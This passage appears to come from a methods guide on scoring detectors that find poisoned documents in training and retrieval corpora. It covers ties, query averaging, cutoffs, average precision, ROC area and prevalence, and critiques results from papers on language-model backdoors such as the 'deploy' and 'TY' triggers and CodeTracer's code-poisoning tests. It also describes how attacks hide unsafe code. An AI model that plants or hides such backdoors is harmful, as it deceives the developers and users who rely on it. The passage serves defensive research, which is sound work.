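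*Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) describes a smaller case from research on recommender systems. One relevant item ties with 30 irrelevant ones, and the system shows the top ten. If the relevant item comes first in the input, it always makes the top ten. If the program orders the ties at random, the item makes the top ten about 32% of the time (10/31). *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) raises the same objection to fixed tie-breaking rules and uses the average over random orderings as its main score.

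Trying every ordering would take far too long for a large group, but *Hashing as Tie-Aware Learning to Rank* (2017) notes that for common ranking measures there are formulas that give the average directly. Precision and recall need only a simple one. Suppose that a documents score higher than the tied group and contain b poisoned ones, that the group has t documents, v of them poisoned, and that the cutoff falls inside the group. Then

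expected hits = b + (K − a) × v/t

Each place inside the group counts as v/t of a hit. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) uses this method for scores from votes, where ties are common. Dividing the expected number of hits by K gives the exact expected precision, and dividing it by M gives the exact expected recall, because both are proportional to the number of hits when K is fixed.

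Suppose the detector in the worked example gave the same score to the 20 documents at ranks 6 to 25, two of which, at ranks 9 and 14, are poisoned. Five documents score higher, three of them poisoned, so the top ten includes five of the 20 tied documents. The expected number of hits is 3 + 5 × 2/20 = 3.5, which makes P@10 35% and R@10 43.75%. The order the sorting program happened to produce gave 40% and 50%. Depending on the order, P@10 can range from 30% to 50%.

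*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) proposes calculating the expected score in such cases, along with the range between the scores of the best and worst orderings, and the bias, which is the score from the program's own ordering minus the expected score. In the example, the bias in P@10 is 5 percentage points. A wide range means that the detector has not really ranked the documents around the cutoff, whatever the expected score is.

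Some tracing tests measure only whether the top K contains at least one correct document, as Recall@10 in *DataDignity* does. With ties, such a test needs the probability of at least one hit rather than the expected number of hits, and *PRAM* (2026) computes it by applying the hypergeometric formula to the tied group. In the example, the five places that the tied group fills contain 0.5 poisoned documents on average, but the probability that they contain at least one is 45%, because they sometimes contain both poisoned documents.

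Near-identical documents may have tied scores. The order of tied documents doesn't affect the number of hits if they are all poisoned, but it matters when a poisoned document ties with a clean one, such as a matched document with a harmless payload. Their scores may also differ only in a distant decimal place because of rounding errors that could change on different hardware. The evaluator can run the detector twice, round the scores to the precision at which the two runs agree, and treat documents with equal rounded scores as tied.

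An evaluator who has to use someone else's scoring script can shuffle the corpus before sorting. The result is then correct on average, but it varies from run to run, so it is better to shuffle many times and report the mean.

### Averaging over queries

Screening a corpus usually produces one ranking, and so one precision and one recall for each K. Tracing produces a separate ranking for each bad output, or query, and papers normally report an average across queries. The two common ways to calculate this average can give considerably different results.

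Suppose a tracer is scored on two queries at K = 10. For the first query, there are two poisoned documents to find, and the tracer finds both. For the second, there are 20, and it finds five.

| | Hits | Planted | P@10 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% |
| Second query | 5 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| Mean of the two queries | | | 35% | 62.5% |
| Pooled counts | 7 | 22 | 35% | 32% |

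The mean weights each query equally, while the pooled figure weights each poisoned document equally. The two precision figures agree because K is the same for both queries. The mean recall of 62.5% describes how well the tracer performs on a typical incident. The pooled recall matters to someone cleaning the corpus, because it shows that the tracer found only about a third of the poisoned documents.

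For each query, K times precision equals the number of planted documents times recall, but this equality may not hold for averages. Here, K times mean precision is 10 × 35% = 3.5, while the average number of planted documents, 11, times mean recall is about 6.9. The check works on averages only if every query has the same number of planted documents, so the figure of 6.1 malicious passages in the AttnTrace test is an estimate.

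Recall is undefined for a query with no poisoned documents to find, because the formula would divide by zero. Some programs skip such queries and others score them as zero or one, so a paper that includes them should state how it treats them.

#### Queries that are not independent

Averaging over many queries adds less certainty when the queries share a model and a trigger. If a researcher trains one poisoned model with one trigger and tests it with 100 prompts that contain the trigger, all 100 rankings depend on the same training run and are scored on the same poisoned documents. A trigger that is unusually easy to trace will raise all 100 scores.

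How much this matters can be estimated from the correlation r between the scores of any two queries. The average of n such queries is as certain as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number of queries = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between queries is 0.1, 120 queries are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and if it is 0.5, to about two. An error bar that treats all 120 as independent would be far too narrow for a claim about other models or triggers, but it could still be fair for a claim about more prompts to the same model.

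Wang and colleagues' test, which used 100 questions per dataset, is less exposed to this problem because the attacker wrote separate poisoned texts for each question, though the questions still share a language model and an attack method. For training data, it is better to train several poisoned models with different triggers, average over the queries within each model, and report how much the averages vary between models. This takes much more compute, which is probably why researchers often add prompts instead.

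### Retrieving poisoned documents with ParityTransformer

Several of these points affect how to interpret the results of an experiment with ParityTransformer, an experimental language model. At each layer, the model represents its input with a few active features from a much larger set. Its developers hoped these features would be easier to interpret than ordinary activations, and one of their tests was finding poisoned documents.

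They inserted the trigger word "deploy" with the target word "confidential" at 1,024 places in the pretraining corpus, and then fine-tuned two versions of a small 12-layer model on the altered text, one already trained on 10 billion tokens and the other on 20 billion. The backdoor worked in both. On 128 test examples, the 10-billion-token model produced the target after the trigger 98% of the time, and the 20-billion-token model did so 100% of the time. Without the trigger, the rates were about 4% and 5%.

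For the retrieval test, the developers mixed 100 of the poisoned documents, chosen at random, with 12,800 clean ones. They made 120 triggered queries by inserting "deploy" at a random position in each of 120 ordinary documents, and used another 120 ordinary documents, unchanged, as background queries. For every query, they ranked the corpus by how similar each document's internal representation was to the query's, then calculated precision at K = 100 and at other cutoffs. This tested tracing, because they started from examples of the bad behaviour.

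They compared three signals:

- raw activations
- Parity Bottleneck features, the features built into ParityTransformer
- features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that a researcher trains afterwards to break a model's activations into a few active features.

With all three signals, triggered queries retrieved more poisoned documents than background queries did. The features of the 20-billion-token model generally did better than those of the 10-billion-token model, especially in later layers such as the tenth. They were roughly as good as the autoencoder features. The developers present the scores as bar charts and describe the absolute precision as low, even for triggered queries.

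With 100 poisoned documents and K = 100, a perfect ranking would score 100%, so the ceiling does not explain the low precision here, although it did for AttnTrace. Precision and recall are equal at this cutoff, and a precision of 5% would mean that the ranking had found five of the 100 poisoned documents. At smaller cutoffs recall has a low ceiling, since the top ten documents can include at most 10% of the poisoned documents.

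#### The misprinted poisoning rate

The paper gives the poisoning rate of this corpus as about 0.078%, in both the main text and the appendix. The correct figure is 100/12,900, or about 0.78%, which is ten times as high. The rate matters because it is also the precision of a random ranking, and a dashed line marks it in the main chart.

If the developers drew the line at the printed rate, it is ten times too low, and a useless detector would appear ten times better than chance. A hypothetical precision of 2% would look like an enrichment of 26 instead of about 2.6. If they calculated the line from the counts, the chart is correct and only the text is wrong.

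A random top 100 from this corpus contains about 0.78 poisoned documents on average. For one query, the hypergeometric formula gives a 54% chance of at least one poisoned document, about 4% for three or more, and under 1% for four or more. At the printed rate, even one would seem unusual.

The developers' main comparison does not depend on the line. They compare the triggered queries with background queries run on the same corpus with the same signals, and the misprint affects neither. The background queries are also a better control than the chance level, because some documents may resemble almost any query. If the poisoned documents were like this, the background queries would also retrieve them more often than chance. One weakness of the comparison is that the triggered queries contain the same word as the poisoned documents, so a plain word search might separate them too.

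#### What the five runs vary

The developers repeated the test five times with different background documents, and their error bars show one standard deviation across the runs. For each version of the model, all five runs used the same trigger and the same fine-tuned model, so the bars show how much the choice of documents affects the score. They don't show how the method would do with another trigger or after another training run, and using more queries wouldn't show this either.

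There is even less evidence for the 20-billion-token model's result, because the developers tested its features on only one of the five datasets. They did this to test both versions on the same documents and queries, which makes the comparison fairer. However, the 20-billion-token model's features may have done better than the 10-billion-token model's partly because of which documents were in that dataset.

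The developers also treated the three signals unequally. They tried 16 retrieval settings each for the Parity Bottleneck features and the autoencoder features and kept the best, but they describe no such search for the raw activations. They ran the search at layer 10, one of the layers where they report especially good results for ParityTransformer. The autoencoders had a different advantage, because two of the 16 examples in each of their training batches were poisoned. The experiment is reasonable evidence that all three signals carry some information about the poison, but much weaker evidence about which one is best.

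## Choosing the cutoff and comparing detectors

The cutoff K should depend on what happens to the documents at the top of the list. People may read them, a second model may judge them, or the developer may delete them unread, and each of these limits K differently.

When people read the flagged documents, K depends on how much time they have. Three reviewers who have four hours each and need two minutes per document can read 360 documents, so K is 360. A language model reads much faster, so when it does the reading, K depends on the cost of each call (CodeTracer's first stage passes on 500 files). If the developer deletes documents unread, K depends on how much clean data can be removed without harming the trained model, which is easiest to state as a share of the corpus.

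*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tests spectral signatures, a method that scores each training example by how unusual its activations are, on several attacks against code-completion models. Deleting the top 2% of the training data removed more than half of the poisoned examples for every attack except prompt-indexing, where the defender had to delete 60% of the data to remove 80% of the poison. Deleting 60% at random would have removed 60% of the poison, so the enrichment was only 1.3, compared with at least 25 for the other attacks at 2%. Deleting 60% of the training data is impractical for any developer. Even for the other attacks, removing half of the poison may leave enough to plant the backdoor.

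An evaluator should state the reason for K next to the score, for example "P@360, because three reviewers can read 360 documents in an afternoon". Scores at half and double that K are also useful, because other users will be able to review fewer or more documents.

### First stages and final lists

In a two-stage pipeline like CodeTracer, recall at a large K is the right score for the first stage, because a poisoned document below the first cutoff is never examined again, while a clean document above it only needs one more reading. The final list needs high precision at a small K, because every clean document on it wastes a reviewer's time or gets removed from the training data.

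Suppose a corpus contains 20 planted documents. Detector A ranks ten of them in its top ten and the other ten outside its top 500. Detector B ranks three in its top ten and 19 in its top 500.

| | P@10 | R@10 | P@500 | R@500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Detector B | 30% | 15% | 3.8% | 95% |

Detector A is better for someone who can read only ten documents and wants to know whether the corpus is poisoned. It would also quickly supply confirmed examples for a method that needs a seed set, such as the one from Pan and colleagues. Detector B is better for cleaning the corpus, if the developer can have 500 documents read. With detector A, ten poisoned documents would remain in the training data even if the developer read its list down to rank 500 and deleted every poisoned document found.

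The advantage of detector B becomes clearer with a second stage. Suppose a language model reads the top 500 from either detector, recognises 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. On average it flags about 17 poisoned and five clean documents from detector B's list, for a recall of 86% and a precision of 78%. From detector A's list it flags nine poisoned and five clean documents, for a recall of 45% and a precision of 65%. In general,

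final recall = R@K of the first stage × share of the poisoned candidates that the second stage flags

so the final recall can never exceed that of the first stage. The evaluator should report both factors, because a better second stage cannot repair a poor first one.

Chen and colleagues warn that false alerts from TRACE, their detector for RAG systems, will outnumber true ones when attacks are rare, and they suggest using its alerts as candidates for a further check. A sensitive setting may be right for that use, even if it produces many false alerts.

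### Percentile cutoffs

Some detectors select a fixed percentage of the ranking instead of a fixed number of documents. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) does this to defend models that summarise text. The attackers alter summaries in a fine-tuning dataset, and the model learns to distort its own summaries without any trigger. In one example, a poisoned model summarised a report on a deadly earthquake as good news, with survivors enjoying a camping trip.

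The defender first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, then computes an influence score for each document-summary pair, which estimates how strongly the pair affects the model's error on 1,000 clean documents. The defender ranks the pairs by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top 20%. In the second stage, automatic checks test these pairs for reversed sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and demographic bias, and the defender flags any pair that fails at least one check.

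Thota and Nilizadeh justify the 20% cutoff by comparing it with 10% and 50%. The top 20% contained 87–89% of the poisoned pairs, while the top 10% contained only 71–73%. Keeping the top 50% tripled the false positives.

With a percentile cutoff, K/N is the percentage itself, so dividing recall by it gives the enrichment. The recall for the top 50% in this table comes from the paper's detailed results on data that was 10% poisoned.

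| Cutoff | Recall | Enrichment | Highest possible enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 71–73% | 7.1–7.3 | 10 |
| Top 20% | 87–89% | about 4.4 | 5 |
| Top 50% | 87–95% | 1.7–1.9 | 2 |

Enrichment is highest at the top 10%, but the detector is a first stage, so recall matters more. Going from 10% to 20% doubles the work of the second stage and recovers more than half of the poison that the smaller list missed. If the second stage takes little work per document, even the top 50% might be reasonable.

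The tripling of false positives comes mostly from the longer list, so we can infer little about the detector from it. For example, if 100 of 1,000 pairs are poisoned and the top 200 include 88 of them, the other 112 are clean. The top 500 must then include at least 400 clean pairs, 3.6 times as many, however good the ranking is. When poisoned pairs are very rare, both lists are almost entirely clean and the ratio approaches 500/200, or 2.5.

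A percentile cutoff is convenient when datasets are similar in size. Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned on up to 30,000 pairs, so the top 20% gave the second stage at most 6,000 to check. In a corpus of ten million documents, the top 20% would be two million, which is too many for a second stage to check carefully. The same enrichment also gives lower precision when poison is rarer. An enrichment of 4.4 gives a precision of 44% when 10% of the data is poisoned, but only 0.44% when 0.1% is.

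A percentile cutoff also returns a list of the same length whether or not the detector works. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures with the default cutoff, the 85th percentile, on image sets that each contained 100 poisoned images. The method flagged 135 images per set, and in most sets none of them was poisoned. A random choice of 135 would have included around 15 poisoned images, so the method ranked the poisoned images as more ordinary than the clean ones.

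#### A final recall above its ceiling

Thota and Nilizadeh report detailed results for nine models and four kinds of attack. At 10% poison, the top 20% held between 71% and 86% of the poisoned pairs, all below the stated range of 87–89%. The enrichment is 3.6 to 4.3, which is still good.

There is a larger problem with the second stage. The same results give a final recall of 84–94%, which is higher than the first stage's recall for every model and attack. For the bias attack on the model Vicuna-13B, the first stage kept 71% of the poisoned pairs, but the pipeline's reported recall is 84%. This is impossible if both percentages refer to all the poisoned pairs.

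The most likely explanation is that the final recall counts only the poisoned pairs that reached the second stage. If so, the recall of the whole pipeline would be the product of the two stages' recalls, which is 60% in the Vicuna example and at most 80% in any other.

One of their tests of adaptive attacks supports this reading. They spread the poison so that a third of it had high influence, a third medium and a third low. The top 20% should then contain at most about a third of the poison, yet they report a recall of 73.8%. If that figure refers only to the candidates, the whole pipeline found less than a quarter of the poisoned pairs. A reader who took 73.8% as the overall recall would think the defence withstood this attack fairly well.

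The 20% cutoff may also slightly inflate the results. Thota and Nilizadeh justify it with recall across all their datasets, which apparently left no poisoned dataset to test it on.

### Measures without a fixed cutoff

A developer who does not yet know the budget may prefer a measure that covers the whole ranking, such as a precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, the evaluator moves the cutoff down the ranking one document at a time and plots precision against recall. The curve shows the precision at each level of recall, so the developer can use it to pick a cutoff later.

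Average precision condenses the curve into one number. The evaluator notes the precision at the rank of each poisoned document, adds these values and divides by M. For the ranking worked by hand, with poison at ranks 1, 2, 5, 9, 14, 40, 300 and 900 in a corpus of 1,000 documents, this gives

average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5 + 4/9 + 5/14 + 6/40 + 7/300 + 8/900) / 8 = 0.448

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the prevalence, here 0.008.

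The first three terms make up almost three-quarters of the sum, so the result depends mostly on the top of the list. If one clean document moved to the top and pushed everything else down one rank, average precision would fall from 0.448 to 0.322. If the last two poisoned documents moved up from ranks 300 and 900 to ranks 100 and 300, it would rise only to 0.456, although a reader could then find all the poison after reading 300 documents instead of 900.

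Average precision therefore suits final lists better than first stages. Detector A has ten hits in the top ten and an average precision of about 0.5. If detector B's three early hits are at ranks 2, 5 and 9 and the next 16 are spread evenly down to rank 490, its average precision is only 0.10. Someone who chose a first stage by this measure would pick detector A and miss half of the poisoned documents.

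#### The area under the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. A random ranking scores 0.5, whatever fraction of the documents is poisoned.

For the ranking worked by hand, the area under the ROC curve is 0.84, which looks much better than the average precision of 0.448 because the false-positive rate divides by the number of clean documents. When nearly all documents are clean, a detector can rank many of them above the poisoned documents and still have a low false-positive rate.

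As an extreme example, suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 20 poisoned ones, and a detector ranks 1,000 clean documents first and then all 20 poisoned documents. The area under the ROC curve is 0.99, because each poisoned document ranks above 99% of the clean ones. But a person reading from the top would find no poisoned documents in the first 1,000, and average precision is about 0.01. The detector could still be a useful first stage, since its R@1,020 is 100%, but the user can't tell from the 0.99 how long the list has to be.

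#### RepT and its baselines

Li, Zhao and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve for RepT, their tracing method that combines activations with gradients. For the backdoor test, they poisoned 250 (5%) of 5,000 instruction-response pairs. Each poisoned instruction began with the trigger "TY", and its response contained an insult. They fine-tuned three models on data of this kind and compared RepT with six existing methods and a variant of one of them.

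| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LESS | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.048 |
| TracIn with layer normalisation | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| TracIn | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| Influence functions | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| DataInf | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| RapidIn | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| LoGra | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

A random ranking would score about 0.05, because 5% of the examples are poisoned. No baseline does better than that on Llama-3-8B, and the best baseline result on any model, 0.113, is a little over twice chance. RepT works on this poison and the other methods in the table barely do, so these results don't show how RepT compares with another detector that works.

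The chance level of 0.05 also limits enrichment on this corpus to 20, which RepT reaches. A score of 1.000 here therefore doesn't show whether a detector would do equally well or fail at a prevalence of 0.01%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested LESS, one of the baselines, on a mix of 250 harmful examples and 4,750 ordinary ones, where its precision in the top ten was 90% to 98%. They attribute its failure in the backdoor test to the close resemblance between poisoned and clean examples.

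They describe the area as truncated at the top k, and the truncation probably inflates some of the scores. In the harmful-data test on Llama-2-7B, LESS found 24% of the harmful examples in its top 250 but has an area of 0.591. If the calculation divided by all 250 harmful examples, the top 250 could contribute at most 0.24. For the area to reach 0.591, precision would have to average about 46% further down the list, although it had fallen to 24% by rank 250. More likely, the calculation averages precision over the harmful examples found before the cutoff and leaves out those the method missed, so a method with low recall can still have a large area.

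RepT's backdoor test result does not depend on this, because its precision at K = 250 was between 99.7% and 99.9%. Recall at that cutoff is the same because there were 250 poisoned examples. An evaluator who reports a truncated area should state the cutoff and divide by M.

### Fixing the cutoff before the test

Setting K to the true number of poisoned documents, as R-precision does, is an unfair test of a filter in actual use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) points out that evaluations often assume a known poisoning rate, and that the rate strongly affects how well spectral signatures work. The method's best settings also depend on the rate.

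The paper suggests a rough way to estimate the poisoning rate without labels. If a model scores far above the published results when tested on the suspect dataset, the dataset is probably heavily poisoned. A low poisoning rate barely changes the score, so this method would miss it.

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) sets K from the true poisoning rate in experiments on images. For spectral signatures, it removes 1.5 times that rate from every class, including classes without poison. In one set of tests, this removed about 17.8% of the clean data for all four attacks, while the share of poison removed ranged from 43% to 97.5%. The loss of clean data therefore depended almost entirely on the cutoff rule, not on the quality of the ranking.

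Knowledge of M can also hurt a detector. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) compared their defence with an older method, spectral signatures, which they let remove 1,000 images from the poisoned class. They describe this as help, because 1,000 was nearly twice the number of poisoned images and a real defender could not easily have chosen that number.

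In six of the attacks, that class had 500 poisoned images and about 5,000 clean ones. At least 500 of the 1,000 removed images therefore had to be clean, and the false-positive rate could not fall below 10%. Xiang and colleagues highlight rates of 10% or less as good results, so even a perfect ranking would only just have qualified. With a cutoff of 500, a perfect ranking would have had no false positives.

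They also tuned the detection thresholds of two other rival defences on the test attacks. For activation clustering, the best threshold was 0.52 with a large network and 0.29 with a smaller one. This tuning favours the rivals, so it strengthens the claim that the new defence is better. But it also makes the rivals' scores higher than they would be in practice, since a defender would have to choose the threshold without knowing which examples were poisoned.

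Evaluators can avoid these problems by fixing K on the development data, together with the detector's other settings. A cutoff based on a budget needs no tuning. Each detector should get the same number of tuning attempts, and a comparison should state what information each one starts with, because a tracer has information that a screener lacks.

### Taking both rates from the same setting

Nearly any detector can catch more poison by flagging more documents, so a true-positive rate should be reported with the false-positive rate from the same thresholds. The headline figures for TRACE, for example, come from two different settings.

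Chen and colleagues also compared TRACE with the tracing method that Zhang and colleagues developed for RAG databases. TRACE, run at the most sensitive of its headline settings, had the higher detection rate in seven of nine tests and tied in the other two. The comparison gives no false-positive rate for either method, and a detector that raised an alert for every question would have had a detection rate of 100% in all nine tests.

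Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that the detection rate alone can mislead. TRACE normally ignores punctuation marks when it looks for influential words. When Chen and colleagues included them, the detection rate rose from 88% to 99%, but the false-positive rate rose from 13% to 73%, which means TRACE raised an alert for most harmless questions.

To compare detectors fairly, an evaluator gives each one the same allowance, for example 500 flagged documents or a false-positive rate of 1% on clean development data, and then compares recall. If each detector has only one setting, the evaluator has to report both recall and the false-positive rate. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* reports both for activation clustering and spectral signatures. Against the Blend attack, activation clustering removed more of the poison (85% compared with 71%)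 and less of the clean data (7% compared with 18%), so it was the better detector. Against the Dynamic attack, it removed less of both, so the choice depends on how much clean data the developer is willing to lose.

### Comparing two detectors across attacks

Attacks differ in difficulty, so a detector's scores vary widely between them. Suppose one detector has a recall of 90%, 60% and 30% on three attacks, and another has 85%, 55% and 25%. Separate error bars for the two averages would overlap almost completely, although the first detector is 5 points better on every attack. A paired comparison removes the variation caused by difficulty by using only the difference between the two detectors on each attack.

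A paired bootstrap estimates how certain the average difference is. Both detectors have to run on the same poisoned corpora and the same trained models. The evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Draw attacks at random from those tested, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each attack drawn, draw from its training runs in the same way, always keeping the two detectors' scores from a run together.
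3. Average the difference between the detectors for each attack, and then over the attacks.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Drawing individual prompts instead would make the interval too narrow, because prompts to the same model are not independent.

The results from Li, Zhao and colleagues allow a small version of this. Besides the backdoor and harmful-data tests, they ran two in which 100 of 1,000 training examples contained false facts, about either silver or Canada. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve for two of the baselines on Llama-2-7B:

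| Test | LESS | Influence functions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data | 0.591 | 0.086 | +0.505 |
| Backdoor | 0.087 | 0.060 | +0.027 |
| False facts about silver | 0.250 | 0.518 | −0.268 |
| False facts about Canada | 0.391 | 0.414 | −0.023 |

On average, LESS is ahead by 0.06. The 95% interval, calculated from all 256 ways to draw four tests with replacement from the four available, runs from −0.19 to +0.37, so the data do not show which method is better overall. LESS would have had a large win if only harmful data had been tested, and the opposite result if only false facts about silver had been.

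The interval is rough, because four tests can hardly represent all the attacks a detector might face. It also leaves out the variation between training runs. With so few attacks, printing every difference, as in the table, is more informative than relying on the average.

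## Measuring false positives among clean documents

A false-positive rate that looks negligible in a small test can make a detector useless on a large corpus. A detector that flags one clean document in 1,000 flags about five clean documents in a corpus of 5,000 and about 100,000 in a corpus of 100 million, though both may contain the same number of poisoned documents.

### Precision from the two rates and prevalence

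Write π for the prevalence, M/N. A corpus of N documents then has πN poisoned documents and (1 − π)N clean ones. The detector flags a share of the poisoned documents equal to its true-positive rate (TPR, the same as recall) and a share of the clean ones equal to its FPR. Precision is the poisoned part of everything flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here is a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.1% on three corpora:

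| Corpus | Prevalence | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned in 5,000 | 5% | 237.5 | 4.75 | 98% |
| 20 poisoned in 80,020 | 0.025% | 19 | 80 | 19% |
| 250 poisoned in 100 million | 0.00025% | 237.5 | about 100,000 | 0.24% |

The first corpus has the same counts as RepT's backdoor test, and the second has the same counts as CodeTracer's default test. The third is closer in scale to pretraining. Hu and colleagues pretrained a model on 100 billion tokens, or 100 million documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens.

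The same formula can be written as a ratio, which is easier to work out in one's head:

poisoned documents flagged per clean document flagged = (TPR / FPR) × (M / (N − M))

The ratio of poisoned to clean documents among those flagged equals the detector's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (TPR/FPR), multiplied by the ratio of poisoned to clean documents in the corpus. For this detector, TPR/FPR is 950. The three corpora have 19, 4,000 and 400,000 clean documents for each poisoned one, so the detector flags 50, 0.24 and 0.0024 poisoned documents, respectively, for each clean one it flags.

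In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, the best-performing fine-tuned model has a precision of 89.3% when there are nine harmless inputs per attack, 43.1% when there are 99, and 7.0% when there are 999. All three figures come from the same ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate, about 75.

Precision is 50% when TPR/FPR equals the number of clean documents per poisoned one. On the third corpus, that requires an FPR of about 2.4 in a million, which is hard to measure. If a detector flags none of n independent clean documents, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is roughly 3/n. An evaluator would therefore need about 1.3 million clean documents, none of them flagged, to show that the FPR is low enough. If the detector flagged none of 80,000 clean documents, its FPR could still be as high as 0.004%, and at that rate its precision on the third corpus would be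 only 6%.

#### One detector on three real collections

Evaluators can seldom check the formula outside a test, because nobody knows which flagged items are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to check it in a case from finance. Their detector used sudden moves in the price of a stock-index future to identify economic announcements, and official calendars showed which detections were real. They ran it on three sets of candidate times.

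| Share of candidates that were real | Share of flagged items that were false |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 82% | 9.0% |
| 10.5% | 81.7% |

Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third. Precision there was actually 18.3%, close to the formula's prediction of 17.7%. The detector's FPR of about 36% could not be measured on the first set, because that set contained no clean documents. A test corpus that is mostly poison has nearly the same weakness, since it contains few clean documents.

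The prediction was this accurate partly because Huang and colleagues used the detector's actual TPR on each set. Based on their counts, the TPR was 90% on the first set but about 66% on the third, so the two rates can also change from one corpus to another.

Recall and the false positive rate can change with prevalence if the detector looks for patterns across the whole corpus. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind for training sets of image-text pairs. Against one attack, it removed all of the poison when 20% of the pairs were poisoned. At each of the four rates tested below 5%, it removed 10% of the corpus but none of the poison. An evaluator who measured recall at 20% and put it into the formula with a lower prevalence would have calculated a meaningless precision. Evaluators need to test such detectors at a realistic prevalence, or at least at several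 different ones.

The true prevalence is usually unknown, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls precision at an assumed prevalence "Precision@π", which is unrelated to precision at K.

### CodeTracer's 40 false positives

CodeTracer traces a piece of insecure code back to the training files behind it in three stages.

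1. The language model GPT-4.1 reads the user's prompt and the insecure code and writes a "fingerprint". This is a structured summary that names the flaw, puts it in a standard form, lists disguises an attacker might use and quotes the unsafe snippet.
2. UniXcoder, a smaller model for code, turns the snippet and each function in the training files into vectors. A file's score is the similarity of its closest function, so a short payload in a long file can still rank highly. The 500 files with the highest scores go on to the next stage.
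3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the fingerprint and answers whether it expresses the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 80,000 clean Python files, randomly drawn from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The poisoned files trained a model to introduce one of three flaws: putting untrusted text into a web page template (jinja2), switching off certificate checks (requests), or opening a server to every network interface (socket). For each flaw they ran eight attacks, which differ mainly in how they hide the unsafe code, for example in comments, under another name or in encoded strings. Seven of the attacks planted 20 files each, and the eighth, TrojanPuzzle, planted 140 because it makes seven variants of each sample.

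CodeTracer had very good recall, missing at most 3% of the poison in each of the 24 combinations of flaw and attack. Removing the files it flagged cut the attack success rate to 3% or less. Each of the ten rival methods missed at least 17% of the poison in every combination.

False positives make up a much larger share of the flagged files than of the clean files. In the jinja2 case of the SIMPLE attack, which writes the unsafe code without disguise, CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files and an average of 19.8 of the 20 poisoned ones. The FPR is 40/80,000, or 0.05%, which the paper rounds to 0.00. Precision is 19.8/59.8, or about 33%, so about two of every three flagged files were clean.

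Across the 24 combinations, CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean files. For the attacks with 20 planted files, precision was 22% to 44%. CodeTracer flagged a similar number of clean files for TrojanPuzzle, but precision was 72% to 83% because there were seven times as many planted files to find.

Someone investigating an incident would have to read only 60 files instead of 80,020. Someone who deleted the flagged files unread would lose 40 clean ones, which hardly matters in a corpus of this size. A precision of 33% is therefore good enough for either use, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the people who contributed the files.

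#### Why accuracy ranks the detectors backwards

Because nearly all the files are clean, the worse detector can have the higher accuracy. All-at-Once, a rival method, gives a language model all the candidate files in a single input and prompts it to identify those responsible. It missed 86% of the poisoned files in the SIMPLE/jinja2 test but still had the higher accuracy.

| Method | Poisoned files found, of 20 | Clean files flagged | Correct labels, of 80,020 |
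|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTracer | 19.8 | 40 | 79,980 |
| All-at-Once | 2.8 | 15 | 79,988 |
| Flagging nothing | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |

Compared with flagging nothing, each poisoned file flagged adds one correct label and each clean file flagged removes one. A detector is therefore more accurate than flagging nothing only if its precision is above 50%, meaning that more than half the files it flags are poisoned. CodeTracer is less accurate than flagging nothing in all 21 combinations with 20 planted files.

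*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the same trap for rare events and recommends using precision to detect it. But precision is undefined (0/0) for a program that flags nothing, so the failure has to be detected from its recall, which is zero.

CodeTracer's printed accuracy counts are also too low in three of the 24 combinations. Each equals the number of clean files it did not flag, apparently omitting the poisoned files it found. For TrojanPuzzle in the socket case, the printed count is 79,972, but it should be about 80,109.

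### How a top-K stage limits the false-positive rate

CodeTracer could hardly have had a high FPR. Only 500 files reach the final judge, so even a judge that answered yes every time could flag at most 500 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.625%. For any pipeline that reads only the top K,

highest possible FPR = K / (N − M)

The limit comes from the length of the list and doesn't measure how well the judge tells poisoned files from clean ones. Rounding hides even more, because an FPR below 0.5% becomes 0.00 at two decimal places. The judge could have flagged 399 of the roughly 480 clean files it read, and the paper would still have reported 0.00.

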